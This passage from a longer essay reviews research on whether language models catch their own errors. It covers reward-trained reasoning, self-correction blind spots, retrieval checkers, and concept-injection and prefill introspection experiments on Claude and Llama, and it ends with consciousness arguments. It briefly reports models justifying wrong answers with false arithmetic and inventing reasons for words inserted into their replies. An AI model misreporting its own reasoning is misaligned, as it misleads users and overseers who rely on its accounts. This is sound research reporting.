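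In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a simpler method. It rewarded a model called R1-Zero mainly for correct final answers and let it develop its own way of reaching them. The model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer reasoning and to reconsider earlier steps in it.

Such passages do not prove that reconsidering caused the improvement. Other researchers soon found similar phrases in the output of base models without this training, often with no benefit. But the scores are hard to reconcile with Marcus's claim that language models can never check their own work. The training rewarded only results, so if awareness of error was necessary for the gains, it must have arisen as a by-product.

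In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) argues that a machine that criticises and improves its own output does not have even rudimentary self-awareness. She says a student who makes a mistake can see why it matters and connect it with the underlying principles, whereas a model only adjusts statistical patterns.

This describes a difference between students and models but leaves its effect unexplained. If understanding a mistake means being able to avoid related mistakes on new problems, experimenters can test models for it. If it means something a model could lack and still pass every such test, it isn't needed for the correction. Šekrst also suggests that relying on outside checks makes a system look less like an intelligent agent, but by that standard a historian who consults an archive would look less intelligent too.

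### Missing one's own mistakes

Models often catch an error in someone else's text and miss the same error in their own. In 2025 Ken Tsui tested this by placing identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, 14 models not specialised in extended reasoning failed to correct 64.5% of the mistakes in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so the models evidently could correct the errors but usually did not.

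An earlier experiment shows how a model's wrong answer can lead it to make further errors. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues asked models questions such as whether a certain number is prime. The models tended to answer "yes" or "no" first and then justify that answer, sometimes with false arithmetic. When the researchers presented the false justifications separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

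One reason may be that a model treats text in its own role differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 questions, then measured how uncertain each model was about every next token in its own answers and in those of the other four. All five were least uncertain on their own text. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was also less uncertain about a given text when it appeared as the model's own reply than as the user's message.

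The effect was almost absent in the smallest models, which had about 2 billion adjustable numbers, and clearest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama did not show it. In the OLMo-3 models, it appeared after the first stage of post-training, at first only for text in the model's own role. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was. When they strengthened this signal, the model became less certain of what came next.

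Someone who is very sure how a sentence will continue has little reason to stop and reconsider. The lower uncertainty could help explain Tsui's result, though neither study tested that link. It would also explain why a word such as "Wait" helps, since the word makes a change of direction more likely. This explanation requires only probabilities. People have similar trouble with their own mistakes, for example when they proofread their own letters.

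### Checking against a source

A model that cannot detect an error on its own may detect it with outside information. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. A program can also check the model's output afterwards, as Lean does with proofs.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 references and invents 100 of them. A program looks up each one in a catalogue, catching 95% of the invented references and wrongly rejecting 2% of the real ones. That leaves 882 real references and 5 invented ones, so the share of invented references falls from 10% to about 0.6%. For each invented reference it catches, the program completes all the steps of recovery, from finding that no catalogue lists it to removing it.

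But an article can be in the catalogue without supporting the claim. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval. Their makers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Some errors were citations of real cases that did not support the tool's statements.

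To catch those errors, a checker has to compare what a claim means with what a passage means. Another language model can attempt this, but it may share some of the first model's blind spots. A second checker is most useful when it tends to make different mistakes from the first. If each misses 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%, but if they always miss the same errors, they still miss 10%.

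### Words put in the model's mouth

A related ability is telling one's own output from text that someone else has inserted. It resembles reality monitoring in people. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested it in the company's Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment that goes as follows:

1. The experimenter gives the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind.
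2. Instead of letting the model answer, the experimenter fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply.
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

Models typically answered that it was an accident. They might have answered this way only because "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To test this, Lindsey changed the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. He recorded the activations produced by a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence, which came before the inserted reply.

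With the pattern in place, the model more often accepted "bread" as its own choice and even made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern for some other word did not have this effect, nor did adding the bread pattern after the inserted reply. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These models apparently used some record of what they had been about to say.

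G. and Lindsey found a similar mechanism in Llama. They asked it to think of a food and discuss it, but wrote the first words of its reply, "Haggis is", for it. They then asked the model whether someone else had written the opening. In five subject areas, it answered correctly with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They chose these five from eight because detection was reliable there, so the figures are not an average success rate.

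The researchers then replaced the stored information about the request with information from a request to describe haggis, so the haggis now matched the apparent plan. The probability of the correct verdict fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, changing the stored request could make it wrongly report, in all eight areas, that someone else had begun the answer.

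The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare the plan with the text only when someone asks. This comparison did not use the internal signal of surprise that affects the model's uncertainty. People show a similar division between detecting an error and being aware of it. The parallel shows that a system can register an error in two separate ways, and that both can consist of calculations. It does not show that the model's report involves the kind of awareness people have.

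A model could also recognise inserted text without recognising false text. If it could perfectly distinguish inserted text from its own, it would correctly identify 3 July as the birthday it had given for Kalai, even though that date is wrong.

### Detecting an injected thought

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

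A low success rate with so few false alarms suggests a strict criterion as well as weak sensitivity. The imaginary checker from the earlier signal detection example would perform similarly with a criterion of 2.33, flagging 20% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones. The comparison is only illustrative, because the model also had to name the concept.

When a concept was injected weakly, the model usually failed to detect it. In one trial with "ocean" injected, it answered that it detected no thought, but added that the ocean remained calm. After a very strong injection of "dust", it described a speck of dust as if it were really there. This resembles human imagination on the threshold account, in which people mistake a strong enough mental image for something real, though one answer is not much evidence for a common mechanism.

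Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into language models while they processed a sentence. At intermediate injection strengths, the models were better at distinguishing the concept from the sentence. They could often report the concept when he asked what word they were thinking about, and still copy the sentence exactly when he asked for that.

The results also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept, so it seems to have needed a prompt that told it what to look for.

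Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result in models whose internal workings can be inspected. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in Qwen-32B and looks for signs of detection in the model's probabilities as well as its answers. A model may assign a higher probability to "yes" after an injection and still answer "no", much as a cautious patient with blindsight may have evidence too weak to meet their criterion for reporting it.

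Researchers dispute how much the models know about the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes evidence from Lederman and Mahowald that detecting an injection and identifying its content are separate processes. Models could notice that something unusual had happened but often made up what it was. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title. In one of its experiments, a model reads a transcript of the test and is asked whether the model in the transcript had received an injection. This is a useful control because an answer that an outside observer could reach equally well does not require introspection.

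Another objection is that the models may only be detecting anomalies, without identifying their source. *Latent Introspection* cites experiments in which models that passed the detection test could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input.

An alarm of this kind would still help correct errors if it led to a search for the source, but it would give the model only the first step of recovery. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

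### Workspaces and lookup tables

If the correcting computation is itself consciousness, as some hold, then any language model that carries it out is conscious. On Baars's theory, the important computation is the broadcast from the global workspace. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and act, and stores its observations and plans for later use. In 2024 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that if a theory like Baars's is right, language agents might easily become conscious, if they are not already.

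Their argument assumes the theory is true, so it cannot be evidence for the theory. Lindsey's experiments don't settle the matter either. If a model can use a record of its intended word to answer a later question, it has a form of access to that record, but the record may be available for little else.

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) tries to show that no scientific theory could count current language models as conscious. He imagines replacing a model with a lookup table that lists the model's output for every possible input. The table behaves exactly as the model did, so it provides the same behavioural evidence of consciousness. Hoel argues that if a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not, its predictions no longer fit that evidence and the theory is false. If it implies that both are conscious, it only restates the behaviour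 and can never be tested. He thinks the same dilemma defeats workspace theories.

A supporter of Baars would choose the first option. The table broadcasts nothing, so the theory predicts that it has no experience despite behaving the same way. This refutes the theory only if identical behaviour is good evidence of identical experience, and few people would accept a lookup table's behaviour as such evidence. The table is also impossible to build, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens.

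Even if no testable theory could count a language model as conscious, the model might still be conscious. Some facts about experience may be impossible to test, as Mazor suspects about fish.

Hoel thinks people escape his dilemma because they are always learning. A fixed table cannot stand in for a person whose responses keep changing with experience. But current language models keep the same internal settings while people use them. Hoel suggests this may explain both their lack of consciousness and their difficulty with new kinds of problems.

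His proposal is relevant to how long a correction lasts. If a user tells a model that Kalai's birthday is in autumn, the model can use that fact for the rest of the conversation because the user's message remains part of the input. In a new conversation, it may invent another date in June. A person who has learned from a mistake usually still remembers the correction in later conversations.

But making a correction last does not seem to require experience. A program can save the birthday in a file and add it to the model's input next time. An email filter changes its own settings whenever someone marks a message as spam. Hoel does not claim that learning is enough for consciousness, so he need not count the filter as conscious. If he doesn't, he has to accept that at least one machine can learn from its mistakes without being aware of them.
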